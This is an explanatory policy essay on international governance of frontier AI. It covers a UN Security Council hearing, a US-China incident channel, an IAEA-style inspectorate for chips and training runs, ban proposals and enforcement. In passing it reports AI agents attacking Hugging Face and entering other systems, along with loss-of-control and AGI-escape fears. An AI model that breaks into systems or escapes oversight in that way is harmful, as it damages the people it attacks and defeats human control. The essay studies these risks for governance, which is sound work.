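Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing warnings. These requests were much more modest than OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an authority with inspection powers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further than Altman by asking for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons and a way for states to verify one another's commitments, as well as common tests and a notification system. Verification is the most demanding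 of these proposals because companies would have to let outsiders check their claims.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a shared definition of AI incidents and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licences for frontier AI. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. He asked for mandatory sharing of full records of what agents do. But he thought the biggest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, and recommended more open-source models.

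All three executives have commercial interests in the answer. Global standards would bind competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) points out that Altman and Amodei had recently called for slower development of frontier AI, yet their companies both released new models within a week.

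The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that the United Kingdom would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global safety standards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). This was a change of emphasis from a year earlier, when David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, told the Council that the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations record.

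Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any "new global governance structure" and suggested that governments build their own expertise and institutions and share good practice (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation but warned against exclusive technology blocs. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to the Chinese news report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). The United States and Russia can both veto Security Council resolutions, so a binding one is unlikely for now.

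### What the United States and China have agreed

Three days later, at the end of a summit in Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work.

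The Trump administration therefore opposes new global institutions but will make narrow deals with its main rival. The incident channel is probably the more useful of the two agreements, since a government that detects a cyberattack by AI agents needs to know quickly whether another state ordered it. But officials can share only what they know, and AI companies were slow to disclose the break-ins of 2026. Unless companies are required to report incidents to their own governments, officials may have little to share through the channel.

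The US and China are still competing hard. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### An inspectorate for chips and training runs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the usual model for a more ambitious body. A country under its safeguards declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare it with the records, and install seals and cameras. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb (8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). If ready-to-use plutonium goes missing, they aim to find out within about a month. The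 agency cannot seize anything, but its board can report a country to the UN Security Council.

An AI inspectorate would start by counting advanced chips. A few factories, mainly in Taiwan, make most of them, so inspectors could record each chip's serial number at the factory and check later that it was in the declared data centre. Next they would verify how much computation each large training run had used. Finally, they or a national body would test the finished model for dangerous abilities.

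The scale of a training run makes it hard to hide from inspectors. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold for a frontier model, needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. They would draw around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

This advantage may not last. A bomb will always need kilograms of fissile material, but if better algorithms cut the computation needed for a training run by two-thirds a year, a run that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in three years. Newer chips are also faster, so the number would be smaller still.

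Chips also have far more legitimate uses than plutonium. The same chips can answer customers' questions and train a forbidden model. An ordinary chip keeps no lasting trace of its past work, so inspectors can't test it the way they test a uranium sample to see how far it has been enriched. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the run, and the inspectors would repeat parts of it to see whether they got the same snapshots. This could work without inspectors seeing every calculation, but the chips would need trustworthy logging, and companies would worry about rivals learning their methods.

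Models are also harder to track than plutonium because they can be copied. An inventory check can reveal missing plutonium but not a stolen model, because the thief leaves the original in place and takes a copy, from which many more can be made. An inspectorate would therefore have to concentrate on the period before and during training.

Even perfect chip counts would have done little to prevent the break-ins of 2026. Inspectors would have had to check network connections and monitoring, much as safety inspectors check a laboratory. These checks are more intrusive than counting chips, and national evaluators could start them without waiting for a treaty.

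### A treaty against superintelligence

Some researchers want to stop the most dangerous development instead of inspecting it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. In November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips and prohibit some research. A domestic ban like the Sanders-Casar bill would leave every other country free to continue.

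A ban still needs inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits an entire class of weapons but created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running an enormous weapons programme. A strict limit on AI training would be especially hard to check. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would have to find clusters of about 290 H100 chips, which would fit in an ordinary building.

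The incentive to cheat might also grow once others had stopped, because the cheat would have no competition. Supporters can reply that a government that understood the danger would not want to be the first to build a superintelligence nobody can control. This reply works only if governments believe it. Jerome Glenn argues in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* that shared fear of nuclear war produced arms control, and that shared fear of an AGI race could do the same. But Cold War leaders had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima. The evidence for uncontrollable superintelligence is much less direct, and the present US government is not persuaded by it.

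A narrower ban would be easier to agree on. Amodei's proposal on biological weapons overlaps with existing law, since the 1972 convention already covers these weapons however a state makes them. The Security Council's 2004 Resolution 1540 also requires every state to have laws that keep such weapons from terrorists. A useful addition would be a duty on states to make their AI developers stop models from helping with these weapons. The Council could impose that duty through a similar resolution, without a new agency, if no permanent member vetoed it.

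### The UN's broad bodies and the AGI panel

The UN has so far chosen to deal with all AI risks together. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue, where governments, companies and others discuss policy. Neither can inspect developers or issue binding orders.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, in July 2026. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, security and child safety, and in it the panel warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Dialogue met in Geneva a few days later. UN Secretary-General António Guterres stressed children's safety there, and the president of the General Assembly talked about sexual deepfakes, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive,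 beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

A rival proposal concerns AGI alone. The Council of Presidents, a group of former presidents of the UN General Assembly, convened nine experts, including Bengio, under Glenn, who heads a think tank called the Millennium Project. The panel warned that AGI could arrive within the decade and escape control, according to the Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). It asked for a General Assembly session on AGI, an observatory to track progress, a certification system, and consideration of a UN convention and an agency. The panel has no formal powers, so its recommendations do not bind any government.

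Fair Observer's opinion piece *The UN's New AI Panel* argues that the broad scientific panel lacks the urgency AGI demands and should make AGI its main focus. The panel's later work answers some of this criticism. By the opening of the General Assembly in September, it had published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, which had happened about two months earlier. A body with a wide remit can evidently study loss of control quickly, but getting governments to act is harder. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the Dialogue's openness to every country as both the source of its legitimacy and its main obstacle to agreement.

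*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, did not recommend creating an international AI agency at the time, but said that states might need one with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious. The events of 2026 strengthen the case for reconsidering an agency. However, inspectors need an agreed rule to verify compliance with, and states do not yet have one for frontier AI. Still, the IAEA existed for more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 gave it most of its present work, and it used that time to develop methods. A small technical body could likewise develop methods for tracking chips and testing models before states agree on a rule.

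### Could anyone enforce the rules?

The obvious objection to all these designs is that nobody can force the United States or China to comply. Less powerful countries have defied nuclear non-proliferation rules. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but only nine have them today. Inspections were only one reason, since American security guarantees also persuaded allies not to build bombs. Inspections can be useful without perfect enforcement if they give other governments enough warning to respond.

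Countries can also enforce standards by restricting access to their markets. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards for airlines but cannot ground them. The US aviation regulator checks whether foreign authorities meet those standards and, if they don't, stops their airlines from adding flights to the United States. Large economies could similarly refuse to buy AI services from countries with inadequate safety rules. This would put pressure on commercial developers, but not on an army that builds a model for itself or a laboratory that gives its model away.

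### Who would hold the power?

An international body could concentrate power further. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and asked all others not to acquire them. In return, the others were offered help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament, which many think the five have not kept. Halting AI development at today's level would similarly preserve the lead of American and Chinese companies. If the body also controlled the computers needed for advanced AI, whoever captured it would have more power than any one company has now.

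The best protection is to keep the international body's job small. Inspectors who count chips and report violations don't need to own data centres or decide who may use AI. Glenn's panel wants states to consider a broader agency that would spread the benefits of AGI as well as make it safe. The IAEA has a similar double role, promoting civilian nuclear power while guarding against weapons. Promotion and safety mixed badly in the old US Atomic Energy Commission, so it would be wiser to give the two jobs to separate organisations.

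Unequal representation is a problem even for a small inspectorate. The Stimson Center objects that the Security Council's permanent members still reflect the world of 1945. The UN's advisory body examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could cover most frontier developers, but everyone else would bear the risk without having a say.

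An AI body could copy the IAEA's board, which has 35 members, some chosen for their advanced nuclear technology and others elected to represent different regions. But the two leading countries might refuse to let a majority outvote them. Incident reporting could include more countries sooner, because it threatens those two less. Australia, for example, may have few frontier training runs to inspect, but it has good reason to want a prompt warning when another country's AI agent enters its systems.
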